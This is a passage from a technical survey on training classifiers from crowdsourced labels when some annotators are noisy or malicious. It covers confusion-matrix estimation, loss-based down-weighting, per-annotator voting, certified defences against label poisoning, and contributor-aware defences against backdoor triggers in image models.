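A second version of the algorithm, which has no theoretical guarantee, learns from one example at a time and shrinks any update that would take an annotator over the cap. It worked best at low and moderate noise. When ten annotators were malicious, its excess error was 60% to 70% of the standard machine's, but it lost this advantage as the number of malicious annotators rose. Dekel and Shamir also tested it on annotators who each labelled a single topic, so that their inputs differed. In all of these tests, a malicious annotator flipped every label, which is about the easiest behaviour to detect. Dekel and Shamir acknowledge that a more harmful strategy probably exists.

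Many crowdsourcing projects can't reliably measure an annotator's average quality, because each person gives only a handful of labels. *Vox Populi* (Dekel and Shamir, 2009) addresses that case and reports, from theory and experiments, that pruning low-quality annotators can still improve the data. *Collaborative Active Learning of a Kernel Machine Ensemble for Recognition* (Hua, Long and colleagues, 2013) says the method trains a model on everyone's labels, then scores each annotator by treating the model's predictions as the truth.

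Pruning works even when the verdict on any one person is unreliable, because the verdicts only need to be right more often than not. For example, the earlier rule that rejects anyone with three or more errors in ten labels often misjudges people whose error rates are 10% or 30%. If the two groups are equally large and the shared model is always right, the rule still cuts the share of wrong labels from 20% to about 10%, though it discards a third of the data. A real model makes mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

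### Estimating how each annotator errs

A cap only limits the harm from an annotator's mistakes, but systematic mistakes also carry information. Dawid and Skene's method uses this information, but it needs repeated labels to learn each annotator's confusion matrix. Khetan and colleagues replace the repeated labels with a shared model. With one label per example, their algorithm works as follows.

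1. Train a classifier on the labels as given.
2. Let $t_i$ be the classifier's prediction for training example $i$. Treat it as the correct class and estimate each annotator's confusion matrix by counting:

$$\hat C^{(j)}_{ks} = \frac{\text{number of } j\text{'s examples with } t_i = k \text{ and } \hat y_i = s}{\text{number of } j\text{'s examples with } t_i = k}.$$

3. For each example, work out how probable each class is, given the label and the person who gave it. With $\hat q_k$ as the estimated frequency of class $k$,

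$$P(y_i = k \mid \hat y_i, j) = \frac{\hat q_k\, \hat C^{(j)}_{k,\hat y_i}}{\sum_{k'} \hat q_{k'}\, \hat C^{(j)}_{k',\hat y_i}}.$$

4. Retrain the classifier $f$ with a loss that counts every class in proportion to its probability:

$$\sum_i \sum_k P(y_i = k \mid \hat y_i, j)\; \ell(f(x_i), k),$$

where $\ell(f(x_i), k)$ is the ordinary penalty for the classifier's output if the correct class is $k$.

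Steps 2 to 4 can repeat, but in the experiments two rounds of training were enough.

If an annotator always swaps 4s and 9s, and the first classifier confuses the two 10% of the time, then 90% of the annotator's images that the classifier classifies as 4s have the label 9. So the estimate of $C_{4,9}$ is 0.9, and by the same reasoning the estimate of $C_{9,9}$ is 0.1. If the two digits are equally common, an image that this annotator labels 9 enters the retraining with weight 0.9 on class 4 and 0.1 on class 9. This makes the swapped labels about as useful as correct ones. Labels from an annotator who answers at random get nearly equal weights for every class.

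Step 2 works only if the predictions don't just copy the labels. Khetan and colleagues want a classifier that fits correctly labelled examples well and wrongly labelled ones badly. If it memorises every label, every annotator looks perfect, as under the standard EM algorithm with single labels. One safeguard is to predict each example with a model that did not train on it. Cleanlab's tutorial *Improve Consensus Labels for Multiannotator Data* uses a software library to score annotators with such predictions, although it starts from repeated labels and a majority vote.

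Khetan and colleagues prove a bound for two equally common classes, with fresh data in each round. Let $N$ be the total number of labels, $r$ the number of labels per example, and $V$ the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of classifiers is. With probability $1-\delta$, the excess error is at most

$$\frac{C\sqrt r}{1 - 2\beta}\left(\sqrt{\frac VN} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}}\right),$$

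where $C$ is a constant and $\beta$ is roughly the weight that the loss still gives to the wrong class. More labels per example reduce $\beta$. They also raise $\sqrt r$, because the same budget covers fewer examples. The table shows how $\sqrt r/(1-2\beta)$ comes out when every annotator has the same error rate and the algorithm has estimated it accurately. Smaller numbers are better.

| Annotators' error rate | 1 label per example | 3 labels | 5 labels |
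|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.56 | 1.93 | 2.31 |
| 20% | 2.78 | 2.62 | 2.76 |
| 30% | 6.25 | 4.67 | 4.34 |

Single labels have a clear advantage at a 10% error rate and a slight disadvantage at 20%. The advantage disappears at 17.5%, which gives the threshold of 82.5% accuracy. However, the theorem applies only to very large datasets. For ten annotators and 95% confidence, its conditions require roughly 390,000 labels.

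In experiments, one label per example remained the best choice even with much worse annotators. On CIFAR-10, with 100 simulated annotators who either knew every answer or guessed, the method closely matched a learner that had the true confusion matrices. On ImageNet, Khetan and colleagues simulated 1,000 annotators and kept the total at 1.2 million labels while varying the number per image from one to nine. The classifier's error was lowest when each image got one label, which allowed more images to be labeled. Each simulated annotator gave only about 1,200 labels, far too few to estimate a confusion matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, so the simulation let them confuse only ten classes at a time. A project with real annotators and many classes would need a similar restriction.

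Khetan and colleagues ran a test with real annotators on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. About nine annotators per picture had marked which of 80 kinds of object appeared in it. The researchers trained classifiers on 35,000 pictures with all of these labels and scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of reported objects that are actually present with the share of objects present that the classifier finds.

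| Labels used for training | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.433 |
| Standard EM | 0.447 |
| Khetan and colleagues' method | 0.451 |
| Final, corrected annotations | 0.512 |

The method closed about 23% of the gap between majority vote and the corrected annotations, and standard EM closed 18%. With nine labels per picture, a shared model can add little. With a budget of only 35,000 labels, one label per picture was again best, and the method's lead over majority vote and EM was largest with few labels per picture.

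### Learning the classifier and the confusion matrices together

Alternating between the two estimates is slow because every round requires training a network. In *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*, Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues learn the network and the annotators' confusion matrices together in a single run. The network outputs a row of class probabilities $p(x)$, which is multiplied by annotator $j$'s confusion matrix to predict the label $j$ would choose. Training adjusts both the network and the matrices until these predictions match the given labels.

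That alone does not settle who is to blame for an error. Suppose there are two classes and every annotator is right 80% of the time. A perfect classifier combined with annotators who are 80% accurate explains the labels. So does a classifier that is unsure in the same 80–20 proportion combined with perfect annotators. Tanno and colleagues break the tie by adding a penalty:

$$\sum_i \text{CE}\!\left(p(x_i)\, C^{(j)},\ \hat y_i\right) + \lambda \sum_j \operatorname{tr} C^{(j)}.$$

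The first part is the cross-entropy, which is high when the predicted label probabilities don't match the given label. The second is each matrix's trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, which are the probabilities of a correct label. In this example, perfect annotators have a trace of 2 and annotators who are 80% accurate have a trace of 1.6, so the penalty is lower for the perfect classifier with imperfect annotators. In general, minimising the penalty selects the least reliable annotators who could have produced the labels, and leaves the classifier as accurate as possible.

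Minimising the trace without any other constraint can give an absurd answer. A classifier that is always wrong, combined with annotators who are 20% accurate, explains the labels equally well and has a trace of only 0.4. Tanno and colleagues exclude this solution by requiring the average confusion matrix to be diagonally dominant, which means that, on average, annotators must give label 4 to a real 4 more often than to a real 9 or any other digit. They prove that the smallest trace gives the true matrices if this condition holds and the model reproduces every annotator's pattern of labels exactly. Individual annotators may be adversaries as long as the average meets the condition. Training starts from perfect annotators, which steers it towards solutions that meet the condition.

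They tested this on CIFAR-10 with four simulated annotators. One sometimes guessed, two confused related or neighbouring classes, and one had the class names mixed up. Only 45% of the labels were right.

| Method, with one label per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain network | 36.0% |
| Khetan and colleagues' method | 56.0% |
| One confusion matrix for all annotators | 59.9% |
| One matrix per annotator, without the trace penalty | 76.3% |
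| One matrix per annotator, with the trace penalty | 77.7% |

Most of the gain here comes from giving each annotator a separate matrix. The trace penalty, which the theorem is about, adds just over one point. The third and last rows differ by almost 18 points. That comparison is the cleanest test in this group of how much it helps to know who gave each label, because the identity-blind version uses the same kind of correction, including the trace penalty.

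The gain from separate matrices was much smaller with real annotators. Tanno and colleagues trained on 240,000 heart ultrasound images, which six sonographers and two non-experts had sorted into six views. For the correct answers, they used images on which three more experienced sonographers agreed. Separate matrices reached 75.6% accuracy, compared with 74.4% for one shared matrix and 71.0% for a plain network. Although the separate matrices improved the classifier only slightly over the shared one, they described the annotators well. They distinguished the sonographers from the non-experts and showed which views even the sonographers confused.

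### Reducing an annotator's weight during training

Loss Adapted Plasticity (LAP), a method by Capstick and colleagues, relies on the fact that neural networks usually learn the patterns in correct labels before they memorise wrong ones, so early in training the loss on a bad annotator's examples stays relatively high. LAP detects this and gradually stops the network from learning from those annotators.

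Every annotator has a counter $C_j$ that starts at zero. The program stores each annotator's average loss over their last 25 batches and compares it with the mean and standard deviation for the others. If annotator $j$'s loss is more than 0.8 standard deviations above the others' mean, the counter goes up by one. Otherwise it goes down by one, though never below zero. The program then multiplies the annotator's contribution to each update of the network by

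$$1 - \tanh^2(0.005\, \delta\, C_j),$$

where $\delta$ controls the speed and is normally 1. At a count of 20 the factor is still 0.99, so a short run of bad luck hardly matters. It falls to 0.42 at a count of 200 and 0.07 at 400. Annotators with a reduced factor also count for less in the mean and standard deviation. Once the worst annotator has dropped out of the comparison, the threshold falls and moderately bad ones begin to exceed it.

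The main experiment divided CIFAR-10 at random among ten simulated annotators and corrupted all the data from four of them. In one version, the four gave random labels. In another, every image in a batch got the same label, drawn at random from that batch. Capstick and colleagues call this flipping, though it isn't the consistent reversal that Dekel and Shamir used. Each training batch came from a single annotator in the first two columns of results and mixed annotators, as usual, in the others.

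| Labels from the four annotators | Standard, separate batches | LAP, separate batches | Standard, mixed batches | LAP, mixed batches | LAP, mixed batches, no names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 67.9% | 67.8% | 69.5% | 69.6% | 70.3% |
| Random | 57.5% | 62.7% | 60.9% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| Flipped | 51.8% | 63.2% | 59.9% | 64.5% | 65.4% |

With separate batches for each annotator and flipped labels, LAP reached 63.2% accuracy against 51.8% for standard training, recovering about 70% of the accuracy lost to the corruption. It made no measurable difference on clean labels, so a project can use it without first knowing whether any annotator is unreliable. But much of the 11-point gain depends on keeping annotators in separate batches. A batch in which every example has the same wrong label pushes the network strongly in one direction. When batches mixed annotators, the gain shrank to less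 than five points.

The last column raises a more basic doubt about whether annotator identity is needed. Here Capstick and colleagues gave every image its own counter, as if 50,000 annotators had labelled one image each. The program then had no information about who had labelled what, yet it did as well as with ten real groups. In these tests, reducing the weight of examples with high loss was apparently enough. Annotator identity did help when the corruption was noise added to the images instead of the labels, raising accuracy from 60.6% to 63.6%.

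LAP's benefit also depends on how often each bad annotator is wrong. Capstick and colleagues combined LAP with an existing method for noisy labels and varied this error rate. When six of ten annotators were always wrong, LAP improved accuracy by 11.6%. When the same six were wrong a quarter of the time, it improved accuracy by 0.02%. They suggest that at the lower error rate, LAP stops using these annotators' labels while the network could still learn from them, and that a more lenient threshold would help.

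LAP helped most late in training. On ImageNet, with five of ten annotators supplying corrupted labels or images, top-five accuracy (how often the correct class is among the network's top five predictions) peaked at 68.1% with standard training and 70.6% with LAP. Over the last ten epochs, standard training averaged 43.0% because the network had memorised the bad data, while LAP averaged 66.3%. Stopping standard training at the right time would have prevented most of that drop without any record of who supplied each example, and in this experiment a validation set with the same noise was good enough to identify when to stop.

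### Real crowds and simulated ones

Simulations tend to exaggerate the differences between annotators. Many of the simulated annotators above either knew everything or knew nothing, and a shared model separates them easily. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for real annotators. In CIFAR-10N, where 747 people relabelled the CIFAR-10 training images, the average annotator was right 82% of the time, with a standard deviation of only six points. With differences that small, there is little to gain from knowing who gave each label. On a set of music clips labelled by 44 people, the standard deviation was 24 points, so knowing this could help much more.

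Wullschleger and colleagues also address a problem with judging people by their disagreements, which is that some examples are harder than others. They borrow item response theory, the statistics of exams, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on both the person and the question. In its simplest form,

$$P(\text{annotator } j \text{ is right about example } i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - b_i)}},$$

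where $\theta_j$ is the annotator's ability and $b_i$ the example's difficulty. An annotator with $\theta_j = 2$ is right 88% of the time on an example of difficulty 0, but only half the time on one of difficulty 2. An error on a hard example therefore says less about ability than an error on an easy one. In one set of experiments they trained such a model together with a classifier, much as Tanno and colleagues do with confusion matrices.

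They compared this approach with several other ways of learning directly from annotators' labels, on six datasets with between 3 and 51 labels per example. Some methods beat training on the majority vote in F1 score, but no method significantly improved both F1 and calibration (how well a classifier's stated confidence matches how often it is right). The best method by F1 appeared badly calibrated. They did not tune the methods' settings, which can change such rankings considerably. Majority vote is also a strong baseline when examples have repeated labels, so these results don't settle how useful a shared model is when each example has only one.

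### When the shared model learns the wrong answers

All of these methods rely on a model trained on the labels they are checking. If corrupted labels dominate, the model learns the corrupted answers, and the honest annotators then seem to disagree with it too much.

A shared model can tolerate more bad labels when they don't agree with one another. In one of Khetan and colleagues' settings for CIFAR-10, about four in five annotators guessed at random. Including lucky guesses, 28% of the labels were correct, while each of the nine wrong classes received about 8%. The correct class was therefore still the most common answer, and a model could learn it. LAP also improved on standard training when six of ten annotators gave random labels.

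Wrong answers do damage much sooner when annotators agree on them. Tanno and colleagues simulated five annotators of handwritten digits, each with a favourite wrong label for every digit. When the annotators were right 30% of the time, the methods could still recover the average confusion matrix. At 25%, all of them failed and their accuracy dropped steeply. This may be because a wrong label can then become more common than the correct one. If two of the five annotators share a favourite wrong label for a digit, it makes up 28% of that digit's answers when annotators are right 30% of the time, and 30% when they are right 25% of the time.

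Adversaries can arrange such coincidences on purpose. If the three adversaries in the running example submit 2,500 labels each, their agreed wrong answers outnumber the correct ones by 49% to 46%, and the shared model learns to label many 4s as 9s. Under Khetan and colleagues' method, the good-faith annotators' confusion matrices then make them look like they label 9s as 4s, and the retraining counts their correct labels as evidence for the wrong digit. LAP would raise the good-faith annotators' counters instead of the adversaries'. Dekel and Shamir's cap doesn't prevent this, because it limits the average pull of an annotator's examples and not the total.

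Giving each annotator the same total weight, as in Hoang's form of training, would bring the share of correct labels back to about 64%, because seven of the ten annotators are still honest. Equal weights don't help when most of the annotators are colluding. With two classes, the problem is symmetry. Wullschleger and colleagues note that in their model, reversing every inferred answer and changing the sign of every ability and difficulty fits the labels equally well. Starting from the majority vote normally selects the right version, but probably selects the wrong one once more than half of the labels are wrong.

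Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2010), in *What if the Irresponsible Teachers Are Dominating?*, studied a milder case, in which most annotators label at random without looking at the examples. They report that their method can still pick out the good annotators. According to Hua and colleagues, it clusters annotators on the assumption that good ones behave alike. Annotators who guess at random share no pattern of answers, so a good minority can still stand out as a group. But a colluding majority would also form a cluster, and it would look just like a group of good annotators.

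## Estimating the labels each annotator would have given

A model trained on everyone's labels learns the wrong answers once bad labels outnumber good ones, and a single adversary who labels many examples can supply enough bad labels to cause this. To avoid this, Dawson and Polikar train a separate model to imitate each annotator, then use it to estimate the labels that annotator would have given to everyone else's examples. Each example then has one real label and an estimated label for each of the other annotators, so a project can decide the final label by vote even though no two people labelled the same example.

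### The three stages

Stage 1 trains the per-annotator models. In the running example, each annotator labelled 1,000 images, which is not many for a neural network, so Stage 1 also uses the other 9,000 images without their labels. Training on both labelled and unlabelled examples is called semi-supervised learning. It works because the model can learn from the unlabelled images which images resemble one another, so a label on one 4 can spread to similar 4s.

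The method doesn't require a particular algorithm to estimate these labels. In one set of experiments, Dawson and Polikar used FixMatch, which has the model classify a slightly altered copy of an unlabelled image and, if the model is confident, trains it to give the same answer for a heavily distorted copy. In another, they used an auxiliary deep generative model, which learns what images of each class tend to look like and can therefore learn from unlabelled images too.

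The model of annotator $j$, written $\phi_j$, should reproduce that annotator's labels, including the mistakes. If annotator 3 labels open-topped 4s as 9s, $\phi_3$ should do the same, and if annotator 8 is an adversary, $\phi_8$ should be a very inaccurate classifier. Bad labels can't be corrected at this stage because nobody knows yet which ones they are. Modeling each annotator separately also means that an adversary's labels affect only the adversary's own model, whereas a model trained on merged labels would learn a mixture of everyone's habits.

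Stage 2 fills in a table with a row for each of the $J$ annotators and a column for each of the $N$ examples:

$$W_{ji} = \begin{cases} \hat y_i & \text{if annotator } j \text{ labelled example } i,\\ \phi_j(x_i) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the running example the table has 100,000 entries, of which 10,000 are real labels and 90,000 are estimates. A voting rule then turns each column into a single label. Suppose an adversary labelled a 4 as a 9. If the models of six of the seven good-faith annotators predict 4, and the models of the seventh and the other two adversaries predict 9, then 4 wins by six votes to four, counting the given label, and replaces it. To filter instead of relabel, a project could drop every example whose given label loses the vote.

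The given label counts as only one of the $J$ votes, even if a careful person gave it and the other nine votes are guesses by mediocre models. Stage 2 can therefore also replace correct labels with wrong ones.

Stage 3 trains the final classifier on the labels that won the vote, using an algorithm that tolerates some noise. Dawson and Polikar chose DivideMix, which trains two networks and sorts the examples by how badly each network fits them. It keeps the labels of the well-fitted examples and treats the rest as unlabelled. Each network sorts the examples for the other, so that neither reinforces its own mistakes. Such algorithms need most labels to be right, which the vote is meant to ensure.

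### Weighing the votes

The voting rule in Stage 2 could be a simple majority. Dawson and Polikar advise against more elaborate methods such as expectation-maximisation, because those methods assume that a particular process produced the labels, and estimated labels come from a different process than real ones. They used a rule they had recently introduced in *OpinionRank* (Dawson and Polikar, 2021), which makes fewer assumptions and gives more weight to annotators who often agree with the others.

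OpinionRank handles one class at a time. For class 4, it turns every entry in the table into a yes or a no and computes $c_{jk}$, the share of examples on which annotators $j$ and $k$ give the same answer. It converts these shares into probabilities,

$$P_{jk} = \frac{e^{c_{jk}}}{\sum_l e^{c_{jl}}},$$

which we can read as the chance that annotator $j$ would recommend annotator $k$. If we start with any annotator and keep following recommendations at random, we visit each annotator a certain fraction of the time in the long run. That fraction is the annotator's weight. Google's PageRank algorithm ranks web pages in much the same way, with links in place of recommendations. For each image, the rule adds up the weights of the annotators who answered yes, and the class with the highest total wins.

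OpinionRank's weights are fairly even because agreement shares lie between 0 and 1, so their exponentials differ by a factor of at most $e$, about 2.7. An adversary who disagrees with everyone still keeps a substantial vote, and no weight can be negative. If an annotator consistently labels 4s as 9s, Dawid and Skene's method can learn to interpret that annotator's 9s as 4s, while OpinionRank can only somewhat reduce the annotator's influence.

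### Two attacks on simulated annotators

Dawson and Polikar tested the method on MNIST and on SVHN, a larger collection of house-number digits photographed from the street. Their annotators were neural networks, each trained on its own small set of correctly labelled images. A good-faith annotator reports the class its network rates most likely, and an adversary reports the second most likely. The examples they print include cases where adversaries gave the same wrong labels that good-faith annotators gave by mistake.

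In the data flooding attack, one adversary submits far more labels than anyone else. In the multiple adversaries attack, everyone submits the same number of labels, but more and more of the annotators are malicious.

| | MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 10 | 5 |
| Images used to train each simulated annotator | 200 | 20,000 |
| Natural error | about 7.6% | about 9% |
| Flooding: labels from each good-faith annotator | 1,000 | 20,000 |
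| Flooding: labels from the one adversary | 0 to 49,000 | 0 to 424,000 |
| Multiple adversaries: labels from each annotator | 5,800 | 100,000 |
| Multiple adversaries: number of adversaries | 0 to 9 | 0 to 4 |
| Runs for each setting | 10 | 5 |

At its largest, the MNIST flood makes up 49,000 of 58,000 labels, or 84%. If the adversary's best guess is right as often as a good-faith annotator's, at least 79% of all the labels are wrong. However, the adversary still has only one of the ten rows in the vote. The flood also helps the good-faith annotators' models in one respect, because the adversary's images come from the same pool as everyone else's, so each of those models has 57,000 unlabelled images to learn from instead of 8,000.

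The comparison included three methods for noisy labels that ignore annotator identity: DivideMix on its own, self-evolution average label (SEAL), and progressive label correction (PLC). SEAL trains a network, averages its predictions over training, and uses the averages as labels for the next round. PLC starts from the given labels and gradually changes those that conflict with the network's confident predictions. Dawson and Polikar left most settings at their published defaults because a real project would have no clean data for tuning them. They present the results as trends rather than benchmark scores, and plot them as curves without a table of numbers.

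Under flooding, all three identity-blind methods failed on both datasets as the adversary's share grew, while the three-stage method stayed accurate even at the largest floods. With multiple adversaries, the three-stage method tolerated a larger fraction of bad annotators than the others, but it also failed once there were enough of them.

Dawson and Polikar also ran the method without its third stage. The two-stage version resisted the adversary but suffered from natural errors, which the vote doesn't fully remove. DivideMix alone copes with natural errors but not with the adversary, and only the full method handled both. Its final stage runs the same implementation of DivideMix as the baseline, so the difference between the two curves must come from what the first two stages did to the labels.

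### What the comparison leaves open

At the largest flood, most of the labels follow the adversary's rule, so no method that ignores annotator identity could be expected to succeed. This makes the flooding result less surprising than the curves may suggest. The experiment shows that knowing who gave each label is very valuable in this situation, but not that three stages are needed to benefit from it.

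Using the record only to cap each annotator at 1,000 labels would take much less work. On MNIST, the cap would leave 9,000 good-faith labels and 1,000 from the adversary, and roughly 16% to 17% of the 10,000 would be wrong. DivideMix might well handle that much noise. But none of the methods in the comparison except Dawson and Polikar's own used annotators' identities, so the experiment doesn't show how much the per-annotator models add to a simple cap. Methods with one confusion matrix per annotator, such as that of Tanno and colleagues, would also have been natural to include.

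The multiple adversaries test is more informative here. Every annotator supplies the same number of labels, so a cap would change nothing and any gain must come from something else. It could come from knowing who gave each label, or from training several semi-supervised models and letting them vote, which often improves accuracy by itself. Shuffling the annotators' names could separate the two, much as Capstick and colleagues tested their method without names. If three of ten annotators were adversaries, each shuffled group would contain about 35% wrong labels, and ten models trained on such groups might still vote correctly on most images. Dawson and Polikar did not report such a test.

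### How well a vote can do

We can use a simpler, two-class task to estimate how much protection a vote gives. Suppose seven models of good-faith annotators are each right 90% of the time, three models of adversaries are each right 5% of the time, and all ten err independently. Every vote counts equally, and a coin toss settles ties.

All seven good-faith models are right with probability $0.9^7 = 0.478$, exactly six with probability 0.372, and exactly five with probability 0.124. Six correct votes are enough to win whatever the adversaries' models answer. Five lead to a tie, unless an adversary's model happens to be right as well. Adding up all the cases, the correct label wins outright 86.8% of the time and ties 10.9% of the time, so the vote is right in

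$$86.8\% + \tfrac12 \times 10.9\% \approx 92.3\%$$

of cases. Ten good-faith models would be right 99.9% of the time. The three adversaries therefore raise the error rate from 0.1% to 7.7%, which is still a great improvement on the 35.5% of labels that are wrong in the merged data of the running example.

OpinionRank does better under the same assumptions. Two good-faith models agree on 82% of examples, while a good-faith model and an adversarial one agree on only 14%. From these rates, the formula gives each good-faith model a weight of 10.7% and each adversarial model a weight of 8.5%. This small difference is enough to settle the most common tie correctly, because five good-faith models now have 53% of the total weight. The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of adversaries.

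| Adversaries out of ten | Correct with equal votes | Correct with OpinionRank's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| 3 | 92.3% | 97.8% |
| 4 | 75.1% | 90.4% |
| 5 | 40.4% | 14.1% |

The drop in the last row happens because adversaries who are wrong 95% of the time agree with one another more often than good-faith annotators who are wrong 10% of the time. Once the two groups are the same size, OpinionRank gives the adversaries more weight. This kind of weighted vote therefore works better than a simple one until there are too many adversaries, and then it fails more abruptly.

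Dawson and Polikar explain the failure in their experiments with Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Under the theorem and its later extensions, a majority of independent voters choosing between two classes becomes more reliable as the group grows, if the voters are right more than half the time on average. In the example, average accuracy is 64.5% with three adversaries and 47.5% with five.

Dawson and Polikar summarise an extension by List and Goodin to more than two classes, which requires voters choosing among $k$ classes to have an average reliability of only $1/k$, or 10% for digits. That can't be enough when the wrong votes coincide. If seven annotators always choose the same wrong digit and three are always right, the average reliability is 30% and the vote is always wrong. Adversaries who report their second guess will often choose the same digit, so 10% is far too low a threshold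 for them.

### When the models make the same mistakes

The calculation's hardest assumption to defend is that the models err independently. The per-annotator models usually share an architecture, a learning algorithm, and a set of unlabelled images. If FixMatch tends to group a certain style of 4 with the 9s, it may do so for every annotator, including those who would have labelled these images correctly. The real labels don't have this problem, but each column contains only one of them.

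As a rough illustration, suppose the good-faith models are always right on three quarters of the images and wrong 40% of the time on the difficult quarter, so each is still right 90% of the time overall. Suppose also that the adversaries' models are right only on difficult images, 20% of the time, so each is still right 5% of the time overall, and that all ten models err independently on each difficult image. The table compares this case with full independence and with the opposite extreme, in which all good-faith models fail on the same images.

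| Errors of the good-faith models | Ten good-faith models | Seven and three adversaries, equal votes | Seven and three adversaries, OpinionRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 99.9% | 92.3% | 97.8% |
| All on a difficult quarter of the images | 93.3% | 86.3% | 89.1% |
| On exactly the same images | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

In the middle row, the vote of seven good-faith models and three adversaries is less accurate than a single good-faith model. Adversaries can change the outcome only where the good-faith models are divided, which here happens almost only on the difficult images. When all votes count equally, the correct label wins on just 45% of those images. Stage 3 can't correct this, because a noise-tolerant classifier will learn the wrong label for a recognisable kind of image if most of the labels it sees for that kind are wrong. OpinionRank raises the figure to 56%, so DivideMix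 receives correct labels for a majority of the difficult images.

If the good-faith models all make the same mistakes, the adversaries do no harm, but the vote is no better than a single good-faith model. The benefit of having ten annotators depends on their models being different. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, found that even giving each model a different random seed reduces the correlation between their outputs and makes the vote more accurate. But a different seed can't prevent shared mistakes caused by ambiguous images or by a bias of the learning algorithm.

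### A similar method with a guarantee

Dawson and Polikar don't prove a theorem about their method, but Levine and Feizi had already proved one for an algorithm with nearly the same structure, semi-supervised deep partition aggregation (SS-DPA). Both methods divide the labels into separate parts and train one model on each part, together with all the images in unlabelled form. The models then vote on each new input. But SS-DPA creates the parts itself, by sorting the images without using the labels, and uses no information about annotators.

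The guarantee follows from a simple observation. Changing one label affects one part of the data, hence one model, hence at most one vote. If class $c$ wins with $n_c$ votes, its lead shrinks by at most two with each changed vote, so the result stays the same as long as the number of changed labels is no more than

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbf 1[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

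The indicator $\mathbf 1[c' < c]$ is 1 if class $c'$ has a lower number than class $c$ and 0 otherwise, so that ties go to the lower-numbered class.

On MNIST, this guarantee protects at least half of the test images against more than 600 changed labels, about 1% of the training set, while the classifier keeps an accuracy of over 93%. On CIFAR-10, it protects at least half against more than 300. Withstanding this many changes requires a great many models, since a vote among ten could never withstand more than five.

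The same argument applies when each part belongs to one annotator, but the guarantee then covers a number of annotators instead of a number of labels. If the models vote 8 to 1 to 1 in favour of class 4, three annotators could have corrupted every label they gave without changing the result, because at worst they could turn 8 to 1 into 5 to 4. This holds whether they supplied 300 labels or 49,000. For a project that can identify its annotators and expects only a few bad ones, this guarantee is much more useful than one about 600 scattered labels.

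The guarantee holds only if training is deterministic and an adversary can't alter the images or the partition. It applies to a plain vote but not to OpinionRank, whose weights depend on every annotator's labels. It means only that the adversaries didn't change the outcome, which may be wrong for other reasons. It also covers only the vote on a single example, but Dawson and Polikar's third stage trains a new classifier on all the winning labels, including those from narrow votes that an adversary could have swung.

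More recent work gives better guarantees for small numbers of models. Levine and Feizi assume the worst case, in which one changed label is enough to flip a model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many changed labels each model's vote really takes to flip, then find the fewest changes that would alter the overall result. On CIFAR-10, ten models certified this way tolerated up to 26.5% more changed labels, for the median test image, than a thousand models under the old assumption. Their main results are for infinitely wide neural networks, which allow an exact calculation. Ten is a realistic number of annotators, so the approach could also work when an attacker has tampered with a few labels from every annotator, a case the argument about counting people doesn't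 cover.

### How far the experiments reach

Dawson and Polikar simulated all of their annotators. A trained network always gives the same answer for the same image, and its errors depend on the image, so another network has a good chance of imitating it. People also make mistakes that no model could predict, so the models may match human annotators less closely. The experiments measure the accuracy of the final classifier, not how closely each model matched its annotator.

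The datasets had to be easy because each simulated annotator needs clean images to learn from, and those images can't then be used for labelling. Dawson and Polikar tried CIFAR-10 but could not train the annotators to about 90% accuracy and still have enough images left to label. They also considered Clothing1M and WebVision, two large collections of web images, but neither has a record of who labelled what, and nobody knows exactly which of their labels are wrong.

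The method also needs a reasonable number of labels from every annotator. The good-faith annotators on MNIST gave at least 1,000 each, about 100 per digit, and those on SVHN gave at least 20,000 each. Training one semi-supervised model per annotator is manageable for ten annotators, especially as the models can train in parallel, but a project like ImageNet, with tens of thousands of workers, would need tens of thousands of models. Every test assigned images to annotators at random. The method relies on this when it uses a model of one annotator to predict labels for another's images, and the predictions can be wrong if the two annotators saw different kinds of images.

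### Later work

No independent group appears to have published a replication. Polikar's group continued the work in a conference paper, *Labeler-Dependent Noise with Adversarial Awareness* (Del Tufo, Dawson and Polikar, 2025), and had earlier applied it to a different threat in *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks* (Dawson, Umer and Polikar, 2022). In the 2022 paper, contributors supply both images and labels. A malicious contributor adds a small pattern, the trigger, to its images and labels them all as one target class. A classifier trained on the merged data performs normally except on images containing the trigger, which it assigns to the target class.

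The defence again trains a semi-supervised model for each contributor. This time the models vote on new images, so there is no filtered dataset or third stage. The other contributors' models are trained on the images with the trigger but not on the false labels, so nothing in their training links the two. In the first test, one of five contributors was malicious and supplied 10% of the data. GTSRB is a collection of German traffic signs.

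| Dataset | Merged data, clean images | Merged data, images with trigger | Vote, clean images | Vote, images with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.0% | 9.8% | 97.6% | 97.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| GTSRB | 93.5% | 0.5% | 98.1% | 97.6% |

The trigger almost completely defeats the classifier trained on merged data but barely affects the vote. The gain on clean CIFAR-10 images comes from the different networks and training algorithms the two methods used, so that column doesn't measure the value of knowing the contributors.

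The defence held up even when three of the five contributors were malicious, with accuracy on CIFAR-10 still above 92% for every trigger. The malicious majority probably lost the vote because its members weren't working together. Each had its own trigger and target class. Each malicious contributor's labels were all the same, so its model presumably predicted that label for every image. The two honest models would then win with two votes for the correct class against one for each of three wrong classes. If the three adversaries had chosen the same target, they would probably have won by three votes to two.

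Crowdsourcing research also fills in missing labels, mostly for a different reason. Crowd workers are usually well-meaning, but each labels only a few items, so most pairs of worker and item have no label. In *Label Distribution Propagation-based Label Completion for Crowdsourcing*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe how these missing labels harm the methods that combine labels, and fill them in before the vote.

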